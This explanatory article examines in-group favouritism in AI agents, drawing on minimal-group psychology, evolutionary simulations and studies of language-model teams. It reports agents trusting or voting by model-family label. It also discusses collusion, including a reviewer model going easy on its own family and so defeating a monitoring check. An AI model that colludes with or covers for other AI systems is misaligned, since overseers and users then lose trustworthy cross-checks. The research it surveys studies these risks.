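# In-group loyalty among AI agents and the risks it creates

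## What is in-group loyalty, and what counts as a group for an AI agent?

In-group loyalty is the habit of treating members of one's own group better than outsiders because they are members. Social psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century, and the question now arises of whether AI agents show it too. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal. Most are language models that can send messages and use tools. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another's results. Developers increasingly build these systems from models made by different companies, and agents can tell which model another agent runs on from its name, its instructions or the header of a message.

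In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents difficult science questions. One team had nine agents, three from each of three model families (a family is one developer's line of models, such as Qwen or Gemma), and every agent could see the others' families. In each round an agent stated its answer, voted for a representative and wrote to two colleagues. Once a candidate had seven votes, its answer became the team's answer.

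The question was how many stars on a list a certain telescope in Chile could detect. In round two, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent it hadn't heard from, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In round three, it received the same wrong answer from both Qwen agents it had written to, and adopted it. In round nine, the team elected the Qwen candidate with seven of nine votes and got the question wrong.

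One run proves little, and the label cannot account for all of this one. Three Qwen agents cannot cast seven votes, so at least four agents from other families backed the winner too. Still, the episode has the features that matter: a shared goal, no reward for taking sides, and an agent that let a label decide whom to trust. (Over many runs, teams that could see family labels also did worse on average than teams that could not.)

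### Favouritism, hostility and loyalty

People use "loyalty" to describe several different kinds of behaviour. Suppose that two teams of agents share a computing cluster. If an agent gives a spare hour of machine time to a teammate when an outsider needs it just as much, it shows in-group favouritism, which means treating someone better only because they belong to the group. If the agent instead spends the hour cancelling the other team's jobs, with no gain to anyone, it shows out-group hostility, a willingness to harm outsiders rather than merely help them less. If it gives up an hour it needs itself so that a teammate's job can overrun, without considering that this pushes an outsider out of the queue, it shows parochial loyalty, a sacrifice for one's own group that gives outsiders' interests little or no weight.

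Research on people uses a term closely related to the last one, "parochial altruism". Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace to Darwin the underlying idea that generosity within groups and aggression between them may have evolved together. Experiments can separate the two. *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* describes a game in which players could pay into a pool that only helped their own group, or into one that also hurt the other group. They paid more into the harmless pool. Most of what looks like hatred of outsiders may therefore be attachment to insiders, at least when hurting outsiders takes a deliberate act. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* counts withholding help as one form that "outgroup hate" can take, but the motive there is harder to infer, because an agent that declines to help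 a stranger behaves the same way whether it wishes the stranger ill or has other priorities.

### Tajfel's minimal groups

*Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) describes how Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist in Bristol, tested how little it takes to produce favouritism. He created groups without anything that might explain bias, including shared history, contact between members and any conflict of interest. Psychologists call these minimal groups.

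Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes an experiment in which sixty-four schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", for example, but they had sorted the boys at random. In a later experiment, the boys judged paintings and learned that they belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", again assigned at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not award any money to himself.

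The boys made these awards by picking one column from a printed matrix. Zuo, Chen and Zhao (2018), in *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism*, reproduce a matrix of the most revealing type, which has thirteen columns. Five of them are enough to show how it works:

| | Far left | | Middle | | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to own-group member | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
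| Points to other-group member | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total for both | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

A boy who wants the most points for his own group, or for everyone, should choose the far right. A boy who cares about fairness should choose the middle. Only a boy who wants his group to be ahead of the other has a reason to choose the left. Each step left across the thirteen columns takes one point from his own side and two from the other, which improves his side's relative position by one point. At the far left, his fellow group member gets 7 points instead of the 19 available at the far right.

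In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) found that boys favoured their own group even when only an almost irrelevant classification separated it from the other. Profit for their own group influenced the boys' awards, while the joint profit of both groups had no significant effect. Tajfel and colleagues found that the clearest influence was the boys' attempt to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even if that meant giving up other advantages. Fairness also influenced their choices.

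*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes later experiments in which the bias survives even when people are told that chance decided their group, so a belief that "we overestimators are alike" cannot be the cause. In another version, people split money between themselves and a stranger, and they sacrificed some of their own gain by keeping relatively less when the stranger carried their group's label.

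A long-standing objection is that the experimental setting encourages the result. Participants know nothing about each other's merit, need or past conduct, so they can act only on the group label. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique from 2026, adds that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Tajfel and Turner had replied to an older form of this complaint that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few did not always conform to it. Their reply addresses deliberate compliance, but it does less to show that people would still act on the label when they have better information. That is the more important doubt for AI agents, which can often see a colleague's work.

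The effect is widespread. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) reports tests of 1,850 people that found favouritism in every country, with the odds of a generous choice more than four times as high towards the in-group. The groups were not strictly minimal, because participants first competed against an outsider for a bonus. The strength of the effect depends on circumstances. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) summarises four decades of studies in which bias grew when experimenters made group identity more prominent or primed loyalty and competition, and shrank when they stressed equality. When Zuo and colleagues made the members of each group compete with one another for a bonus, favouritism vanished. A developer who writes an agent's instructions controls all of these conditions, often without thinking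 of them as social.

### Scarcity and status

According to realistic conflict theory, which Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues developed from studies of boys at summer camps, groups become hostile to each other when their interests conflict. Competing for the same scarce resource makes groups rivals and strengthens members' attachment to their own group. Working toward a goal that neither group can reach alone reduces the hostility.

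Tajfel and Turner proposed social identity theory to explain why the minimal groups competed even though they had nothing to fight over. They argued that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and want that image to be good. People judge their group by comparing it with others, so they look for some respect in which it beats a relevant rival. In the experiments, money was the only available basis for comparison.

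Under realistic conflict theory, two groups that have plenty of everything have no reason to be hostile, whereas social identity theory predicts that favouritism will persist because each group still wants to be ahead of the other. Realistic conflict theory also implies that a group with less should resent a group with more. But Tajfel and Turner pointed to subordinate groups that had long thought well of the dominant group and poorly of themselves, and whose antagonism grew only when they began to reject that view. They meant social identity theory to supplement realistic conflict theory, and both mechanisms can operate at once.

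This suggests a simple experiment for AI agents, in which the group labels stay fixed and the amount to share varies. If favouritism disappears when there is no shortage, the problem is incentives, and a larger budget might solve it. If favouritism persists, the label itself needs attention. However, social identity theory assumes that people want to protect their self-image, and making the same choices as Tajfel's schoolboys would not show that a language model has a self-image to protect.

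### The groups an agent can belong to

For most practical purposes, an AI agent's group is whichever one its instructions and messages assign to it. A person usually knows which groups he belongs to, but an agent may not be able to identify its own. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked models which model family they came from, the models named the right one in 28 of 80 answers without a label. When given a false label, the models repeated it in 186 of 240 answers.

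The possibilities differ in how much lies behind the label:

- an arbitrary label, such as a colour, with nothing behind it at all;
- a team, whose members share a task and perhaps a score;
- a model family, whose members share a developer and much of their training;
- copies of the same model, which are likely to reason alike;
- agents that serve one owner, and so have interests in common;
- AI systems in general, as opposed to humans.

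One agent can belong to all of these groups at once. For example, it may be a Qwen model on a "blue" team, working for one company alongside agents that work for another. Its loyalty to one group may then conflict with its loyalty to another.

An agent can also have legitimate reasons to favor members of some of these groups, most clearly its own copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-duplicate should cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. An agent that reasons this way treats its copies better than strangers without caring about them.

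### Loyalty or duty

Agents also take sides because somebody has told them to. An agent that haggles over a price for its user favours the user over the seller, as the user expects. Hammond and colleagues use the term "principal" for the person or organisation an agent acts for. Serving a principal is a duty, but it can produce the same behaviour as group loyalty.

An experimenter can distinguish group loyalty from an agent doing its job by changing the agents' labels while keeping their assignments the same. For example, a buyer's agent might have a blue tag, while the seller's agent and a third agent offering the buyer a rival deal both have red tags. The experimenter then gives the buyer's agent a red tag. If it bargains as hard as before, it was doing its job. If it now goes easier on the red agents, it is favouring them because they share its tag.

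Del Giudice and colleagues ran a test of this kind on agents that had to elect a leader and had no duty to any model family. They shuffled the family labels so that each model had a false one. A Qwen model labelled as GPT then told another agent that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence", and moved its vote to a candidate with the GPT label. Across these runs, the agents' camps matched the announced families much more closely than the real ones.

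The swap has two limits. If an agent learns whom it serves only from the label, it will follow the label out of duty, so it has to learn its assignment some other way. A family name may also carry a reputation, as it did for the Qwen agent in the telescope case, and a swap moves the reputation along with the name. To address the second problem, Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the names with colours such as teal and coral, which have no record of being "usually reliable", and found that the agents still split along the labels.

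### Games and failures

Researchers often measure cooperation with simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets, say, 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because the other player may retaliate against a defection in later rounds.

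The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor *r*, which is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*, and divides it equally. Player *i* therefore ends with

*e* − *c*ᵢ + (*r*/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions).

Every point a player puts in creates *r* points for the group but returns only *r*/*n*, less than one point, to that player. For example, four agents start with 10 points each, and the pot doubles whatever they put in. If all give everything, each ends with 20. If one gives nothing and the rest give everything, it ends with 25 and the other three with 15 each. If nobody gives, each keeps its 10.

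Zuo and colleagues note that people usually cooperate more with their own group in both games. A single defection against an outsider is poor evidence of bias, since an agent can gain by defecting against anyone. Bias shows up more clearly when the same agent, with the same payoffs, cooperates more often with agents who carry one label than with those who carry another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two agents from different groups who cooperate only with their own kind earn 2 points between them, when they could have earned 6 by cooperating.

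Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot align their actions. In one of their experiments, a driving model trained to pull right for an ambulance met one trained to pull left, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Loyalty played no part in those failures, but it did in the telescope case, where every agent needed the team to be right and at least one chose the wrong answer because of a label.

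Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. Examples include mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the ruin of a shared resource. They cite a test in which language models managed a shared lake, pasture or pollution limit, and even the best models of 2024 sustained the resource only 54 per cent of the time. Group loyalty can add to such failures if agents limit their own use for the sake of their group but take what another group needs.

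Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason not to want, and it is usually secret and harmful to a third party. When petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Stronger bonds between agents make collusion worse, so a remedy for the other failures, such as training agents to cooperate more readily, could aggravate this one. Hammond and colleagues warn that several methods for keeping AI safe depend on models not cooperating, as when one model checks another's work. A reviewer that was lenient towards models from its own family would defeat the check, even if the two models exchanged no messages.

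## Why would agents favour their own group?

Tajfel and Turner argued that people favour their own groups because they want to think well of them. Simulated agents can also come to favour their own kind, even if they have no self-image and only two or three inherited traits. Favouritism spreads among them because, under certain conditions, agents that practise it leave more copies of themselves than agents that don't.

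### Ethnocentrism on a grid

The best-known simulation of this kind is *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod. Their agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose edges wrap around. Each agent has one of four colours, which serves as its tag, and two further traits that settle whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. These two traits produce four strategies:

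- ethnocentric agents help only their own colour;
- altruists help everyone;
- egoists help nobody;
- traitors help only other colours.

The grid starts empty, and each round has four steps. First, a newcomer with random traits arrives on an empty square. Second, every agent begins with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing and plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma with each adjacent agent. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3 points. Third, each agent may reproduce if there is an empty square beside it. The offspring inherits its parent's traits, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating. Fourth, each agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying, which frees up space.

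After runs of 2,000 rounds, about 76 per cent of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative.

The odds of reproducing explain most of this result. An agent that exchanges help with four neighbours has a 20 per cent chance of reproducing, which is the base rate of 12 per cent, minus 4 points for the help it gives, plus 12 for the help it receives. An egoist among egoists has only the base 12 per cent. Offspring settle next to their parents, so helpers mostly live among helpers. An egoist born inside such a cluster does better at first, with 24 per cent, but its own offspring soon surround it and give it nothing. At the edge of the cluster, an altruist lowers its own chance of reproducing by helping neighbours of another colour, who may give nothing back. An ethnocentric agent avoids that loss by helping only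 its own colour, which is a rough guide to who is a relative.

Researchers disagree about how much of the cooperation depends on the colours. Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouritism can be necessary for cooperation when helping is a large sacrifice for the helper. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, a later reanalysis, found that cooperation reaches higher levels when the model has no groups, and that the original findings are sensitive to the model's assumptions about geography. If so, agents cooperate because they live next to their relatives, and favouritism is a by-product.

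### Tags and cheats

An earlier model did without the geography. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, gave each of 100 agents a tag *t*, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance *T*. Agent A helps agent B only if their tags are close enough:

|*t*ₐ − *t*ᵦ| ≤ *T*ₐ

Helping lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. Each agent then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer has an offspring, which may mutate. The agents remember nothing and almost never meet again, so they cannot repay a favour or punish a refusal.

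Even so, agents helped in 73.6 per cent of encounters over 30,000 generations. At first, intolerant agents spread because they received help from tolerant agents and gave little. In one typical run, the donation rate fell to 43 per cent by generation 70. Then a few small clusters of agents with nearly identical tags began to prosper by helping one another, and one cluster grew to about three quarters of the population. Its members' tolerance drifted upwards until a less tolerant mutant with a similar tag exploited them and founded the next cluster. This cycle repeated indefinitely.

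The result depends on the settings. The donation rate was only 4.3 per cent with two chances to help per generation instead of three, and it fell from 73.5 to 2.2 per cent when the cost of helping rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

It depends even more on what a cheat can do. Tolerance in the original model could not fall below zero, so two agents with exactly the same tag always helped each other. As a cluster aged, up to 97 per cent of its members came to share one tag, which left most of them with no way to refuse. Later simulations kept the other settings and added real cheats, which carry the tag, collect the help and give none:

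| What an agent can do | Share of encounters with help |
|---|---|
| It must help anyone with an identical tag | about 74% |
| It can refuse everyone, but any upward mutation in tolerance makes it help again | 1.5% |
| It can switch helping off, and a mutation can switch it back on | 1.6% |
| It can switch helping off for good | 0% |

In the model, the population as a whole can keep cooperating even when cheats ruin one cluster. If cheats arise rarely enough, another cluster with a different tag and more reliable members can grow in the meantime. Small neighbourhoods also help. When agents on a ring can deal only with the agent on either side, the 1.5 per cent in the table rises to 55.8 per cent. But permanent cheats took over under every setting that researchers tried, usually within 10 to 20 generations.

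Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of Contingent Altruism When Cooperation Is Expensive*, also point out that the tag model assumes a bias towards similar agents from the outset, and that without this bias tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation. A tag is worth following only while it predicts how the agent displaying it will behave. A model name in a message header is a tag that any agent can display.

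### How often like must meet like

Both models work because helpers meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri, 2022) calculates how much more often they need to meet. In its model, people from several groups play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. With probability *p*, a player meets someone who follows the same strategy. Otherwise the partner is random, and belongs to the player's group with probability β, the group's share of the population.

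Suppose that everyone in a group is an egoist and a few members turn parochial, which means that they cooperate with their own group and defect against everyone else. When parochialists meet each other, each gains *b* − *c*, whereas two egoists gain nothing. In random meetings, parochialists receive the same treatment as egoists but pay *c* whenever the partner comes from their own group. Parochialism therefore does better if

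*p*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*β, or *p* > *c*β / (*b* − *c*(1 − β)).

If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and there are two equal groups, the threshold is 0.2, meaning that one meeting in five has to be with a player of the same kind. For a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, the threshold is only about 0.05, because members of a small group rarely meet one another by chance and a parochialist among them seldom loses anything by helping an egoist. For the majority, it is about 0.31. When the share of meetings with the same kind of player is between 0.05 and 0.31, the minority is parochial and the majority is selfish.

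Universal cooperators die out in this model, however often people meet others with the same strategy, because parochialists receive the same help but give up nothing to help outsiders. Parochialism is then the best available outcome, worse than general cooperation but better than general egoism. This conclusion depends on how people meet. Bilancini and colleagues point out that general cooperation can survive if people tend to meet others who take the same action, instead of others who follow the same full strategy.

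Splitting a group into smaller ones can raise or lower overall cooperation. In the earlier example, the majority of nine tenths is selfish if *p* is 0.1. If it splits into five equal groups, each makes up 18 per cent of the population and has a threshold of about 0.08, so all five become parochial and cooperation rises. Splitting a group that is already parochial lowers cooperation, because its members then meet fewer people they are willing to help.

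### Altruism and war

The agents in these models withhold help from outsiders but never attack them. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates how hostility could also spread. Its population resembles prehistoric foragers and is divided into 20 groups, each with 26 members per generation. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant.

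Both altruism and parochialism leave the individual worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares, so only a twenty-sixth of it comes back to the altruist. Parochials are hostile to other groups, so they miss the gains that tolerant people make from peaceful contact. Selection within each group therefore works against both traits, and neither could have spread alone.

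War changes this. Groups meet in pairs every generation, and a meeting is more likely to turn hostile when either group has many parochials. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, since tolerant people have no quarrel with outsiders and non-altruists will not risk death for their group. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, so evenly matched groups avoid war. Suppose that 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other are fighters. A hostile meeting then leads to war one time in five. In that war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losers' survivors also die, and the winners' children fill the empty places.

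The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In one, about 15 per cent of people were altruists, about 15 per cent were parochial, and most meetings were peaceful. In the other, about 85 per cent were altruists, about 85 per cent were parochial, three quarters of meetings were hostile, and 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation. The population could change from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations.

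A fighter in this model would have more children if he gave up fighting, even allowing for the greater risk that his group would lose. The trait survives because groups with many fighters mostly fight groups with few, and defeat them, so the gains from a victory go largely to other fighters.

Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence for the genes in their model, and that they have shown only that such genes could have spread this way. The effect weakens as groups get larger and as more people move between them. Mark Dyble's 2021 paper on the evolution of altruism through war reports that the results of such models depend heavily on how the population is divided and on the death rates of fighters and civilians. The experiments on people described earlier are another reason for caution, since players who could help their group without hurting the other one mostly preferred to do so.

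Hostile attitudes can also spread without any killing. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Roger Whitaker, Gualtiero Colombo and David Rand, 2018) simulates agents that form groups around a shared level of prejudice against outsiders. The agents help others according to their reputation for helping (indirect reciprocity) and copy the attitudes of agents that earn more. Prejudice rose together with cooperation among insiders. Contact with outsiders, learning from them and the number of subpopulations all affected the outcome, and populations whose members kept more to their own group had more of both cooperation and prejudice. Prejudice can spread this way among agents with little intelligence, because they only need to notice who is doing well and imitate them.

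### Expecting something back

The explanations so far work over generations, but the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed one that works within a single decision. In his account, people favour insiders because they expect better treatment from them. They treat the group as a network of favours. Someone who helps a fellow member expects help from other members, not repayment from that person, and expects the group to exclude anyone known not to help.

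This account and social identity theory make different predictions when only one side knows the other's group. Suppose Ann knows that Bob is in her group, but also knows that he cannot see which group she is in. Bob has no reason to treat her as an insider, so she has no reason to expect anything extra from him. Ann should not favour Bob if favouritism comes from expected reciprocity, but she should still favour him if it comes from attachment to the group. *Bounded Generalized Reciprocity* (Yamagishi, Jin and Kiyonari, 1999) reports experiments of this kind with minimal groups. Players cooperated more with their own group when both sides knew each other's membership, but not when only one side knew.

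Later evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, combined 212 results from experiments on people. They found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time.

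The favouritism effect was 0.42 when each person's result depended on what the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.19 when one person divided money and the other could not respond. It was also stronger when both people knew each other's group. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to account for a good part of favouritism in people, but the remaining 0.19 needs another explanation, such as social identity. Balliet and colleagues also found that people favoured insiders by being more generous to them, not by treating outsiders more harshly, which fits badly with the idea that favouritism arose mainly from war.

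The same test would work more cleanly on AI agents, because an experimenter can show an agent its partner's label and tell it that the partner cannot see the agent's own label.

### Helping one's copies

An agent may also have a reason to cooperate that people rarely have: its partner makes decisions in the same way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is enough to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In the paper's set-up, two people each write a policy to play for them. Before choosing, each policy receives one number indicating how different the two policies are.

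In their simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold θ. The player cooperates if the reported difference is at most θ and defects otherwise. The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

If both people choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers to 0.9 to cheat a little. The gap is then 0.1, so her policy defects when the noise is above 0.8, which happens 20 per cent of the time. But the gap also makes the other policy defect 10 per cent of the time. With these payoffs, each defection gains 1 point for the person who defects and loses the other person 3. She gains 0.2 points from her own defections and loses 0.3 from her opponent's, so she ends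 with 2.9 instead of 3. Neither person can gain by changing their threshold, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

Unlike the tags in the earlier models, this signal is hard for a cheat to exploit. It compares how the two policies make the decision, so cheating itself makes a policy look different.

Learning to cooperate in this way is harder than showing that it is possible. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, with each adapting to the other in turn. Across all 26 runs that began from random networks, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and random opponents, and 26 of these runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score was about −2.8, on a scale where full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. The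 networks lost some of their initial cooperativeness as they adapted to each other.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models respond to a similarity score without special training. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma, for example 70 per cent. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Six of those eight switched to full cooperation once the score reached a level between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent (70 per cent of the time) and not at all at 100.

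The models' written reasoning suggests self-interest more than loyalty. They mostly argued that cooperating would earn them more points, because a similar player would probably make the same choice, and they seldom mentioned the good of both players. Under the payoffs from the previous section, each player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 5. Suppose that if one player switched from cooperating to defecting, the other would switch too with probability *s*. Defecting would then earn 1 × *s* + 5 × (1 − *s*) points on average, and cooperating would earn 3, so cooperating is better when *s* is above one half.

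Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent should ignore the similarity and defect, because its choice does not affect the other agent's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the choices of the people who write the policies, because changing one policy does change the signal the other receives.

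A language model that reads a similarity score in its instructions has no guarantee that the score predicts how the other agent will play. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how anyone plays. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the score as noise, but at a score of 100 per cent DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. When the models themselves rated how similar their answers and reasoning were, they generally gave high ratings, even on an expert-level exam where their answers often differed.

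Helping a true copy can therefore be a sound decision, whereas cooperating because of a coin toss is much closer to what Tajfel's schoolboys did. Either kind of cooperation can become collusion if the agents work together against their users.

### Rival teams of language models

People cooperate with strangers even when they expect never to meet them again. Neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups explains this well alone, but the theory of super-additive cooperation holds that the two together produce it. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested the theory on three small open models. Six agents running on the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, each agent played all the others, without teams. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other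 team. In the third, the teams competed but agents played everyone, including their teammates. The agents saw the moves only as "action a" and "action b".

| Share of cooperative moves | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most under the combination, and most of the increase came from games between teammates. Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and state of the game.

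The design leaves open a simpler explanation, which is that agents who cooperate with teammates may just be following their instructions rather than showing loyalty. Agents were told to seek the highest personal score in the first condition, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. Those in the second condition had no teammates to play against, so they had no chance to cooperate within their team. Cooperating with a teammate serves the group goal, because under the scoring rules in the agents' instructions, two teammates who cooperate add 6 points to their team's total, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do.

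Cooperation on the first move is harder to explain this way, because the agents did not yet know who their opponent was or which team it was on. It rose from 27 per cent with repeated play alone to 39 per cent with both conditions for Qwen3, and from 29 to 43 per cent for Phi-4. But two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an agent told to raise its team's score had some reason to start by cooperating. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two rates also overlap slightly for each model.

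### From evolved agents to trained ones

Tonini and Galke kept the models' weights fixed, so no agent reproduced, died or passed on a strategy. Any changes in the agents' behaviour came from their instructions and the record of play. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, favouritism spreads because agents that practise it score higher and leave more offspring. Developers train most language models before the models meet the agents they will work with, and a model that does badly in one of these games does not disappear.

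A label is also weaker evidence of behaviour for language models than for the agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, where a child inherits its colour and strategy together. An operator can use a line of text to give a language model any label without changing the model, as Del Giudice and colleagues did when they shuffled the family names. A true family name is a partial exception, because models from one developer share much of their training.

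Language models don't have to rely on labels as simulated agents do. Riolo's agents could observe only a partner's tag, but a language model can often read what its partner has done and reason about what it will do next. The killing and resettlement in Choi and Bowles's model have no obvious counterpart among agents that share a computing cluster.

Selection could still occur in another form. Riolo and colleagues note that their model also describes a fixed population in which each agent copies the tag and tolerance of a more successful one. Something similar would happen if developers trained agents against each other and kept the highest scorers, or if customers kept switching to whichever agents earned the most. Favouritism could then spread for the same reasons as in the simulations, provided that agents with the same label met often enough and cheats could not easily copy the label.

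## How does loyalty inside groups cause losses between them?

Favouritism can leave a population of agents worse off because agents pass up chances to help outsiders and may help their own group in ways that harm everyone else. An example with twelve agents shows how large each loss can be.

### Twelve agents

Each of the twelve agents decides once whether to help each of the others, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 decisions. The helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3, so each act of help raises the combined total by 2.

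The decision depends on how much weight an agent puts on the other agent's points compared with its own. A weight of 1 means that it values both agents' points equally, and a weight of 0 means that it ignores the other agent's points. The agent helps when the weight is above one third, because 3 times the weight is then greater than 1.

| Who helps whom | Acts of help | Points created |
|---|---|---|
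| Everyone helps everyone | 132 | 264 |
| Agents help only their own group (two groups of six) | 60 | 120 |
| Agents help only their own group (three groups of four) | 36 | 72 |
| Nobody helps anybody | 0 | 0 |

With two groups, 72 of the decisions concern an outsider, and refusing to help in every one gives up 144 points. The loss is larger with three groups. Loyal agents still do much better than selfish ones, who create nothing.

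That changes if the agents have another option. Suppose that an agent can pay 1 point to give an in-group member 3, but that this takes 5 from an outsider. On a shared computing cluster, for example, an agent could spend time moving a teammate's job up the queue by cancelling an outsider's job that had almost finished. The act destroys 3 points overall. An agent that puts weight *a* on in-group members and weight *b* on outsiders performs it when

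3*a* − 5*b* > 1.

A loyal agent with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 performs the act because it gives outsiders' losses no weight, even if it doesn't dislike them. Forty such acts, between three and four per agent, destroy 120 points, which is everything the two groups gained by helping their own members. Any more would leave the twelve agents worse off than if they had all been selfish, since a selfish agent would never give up a point to help a teammate.

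If *a* is 1, a weight above 0.4 on outsiders prevents the act. That is more than the one third needed for ordinary help, so an agent with a weight of 0.35 would help outsiders at every opportunity and still cancel their jobs. Less loyal agents need less concern for outsiders to refrain from the act. If *a* is 0.5, a weight above 0.1 is enough. An agent that puts the same weight on everyone never performs the act, however high that weight is.

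Each group also has a reason to keep harming the other. If neither group harms the other, each earns 60 points from helping its own members. If only one group performs 20 harmful acts, it ends with 100 points and the other with −40. If both do, each ends with 0. A group gains 40 points by harming the other whatever the other does, so the two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The intergroup prisoner's dilemma

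Psychologists study this problem with a game they call the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Players can keep their money or pay some into a pot that benefits their own group and harms another. Mäs and Dijkstra (2014), in *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?*, used a version with two groups of three. Each player has 10 units. Every unit that a player pays in adds 2 units to the group's pot and takes 1.5 from the other group's, and the members of each group share their pot equally. Each player therefore ends with:

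| | Other group pays nothing | Other group pays everything |
|---|---|---|
| Own group pays nothing | 10 | −5 |
| Own group pays everything | 20 | 5 |

A player who contributes 1 unit gets only two thirds of it back, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all six players are selfish, they avoid the conflict and keep their 10 units.

Mäs and Dijkstra compared this game with one in which each payment added 1.5 units to the other group's pot, to test whether people pay because they want to hurt the other group. If so, people should have paid more when their payments hurt that group, but the experiments found no sign of this. The test assumes that players respond only to what their own group members pay.

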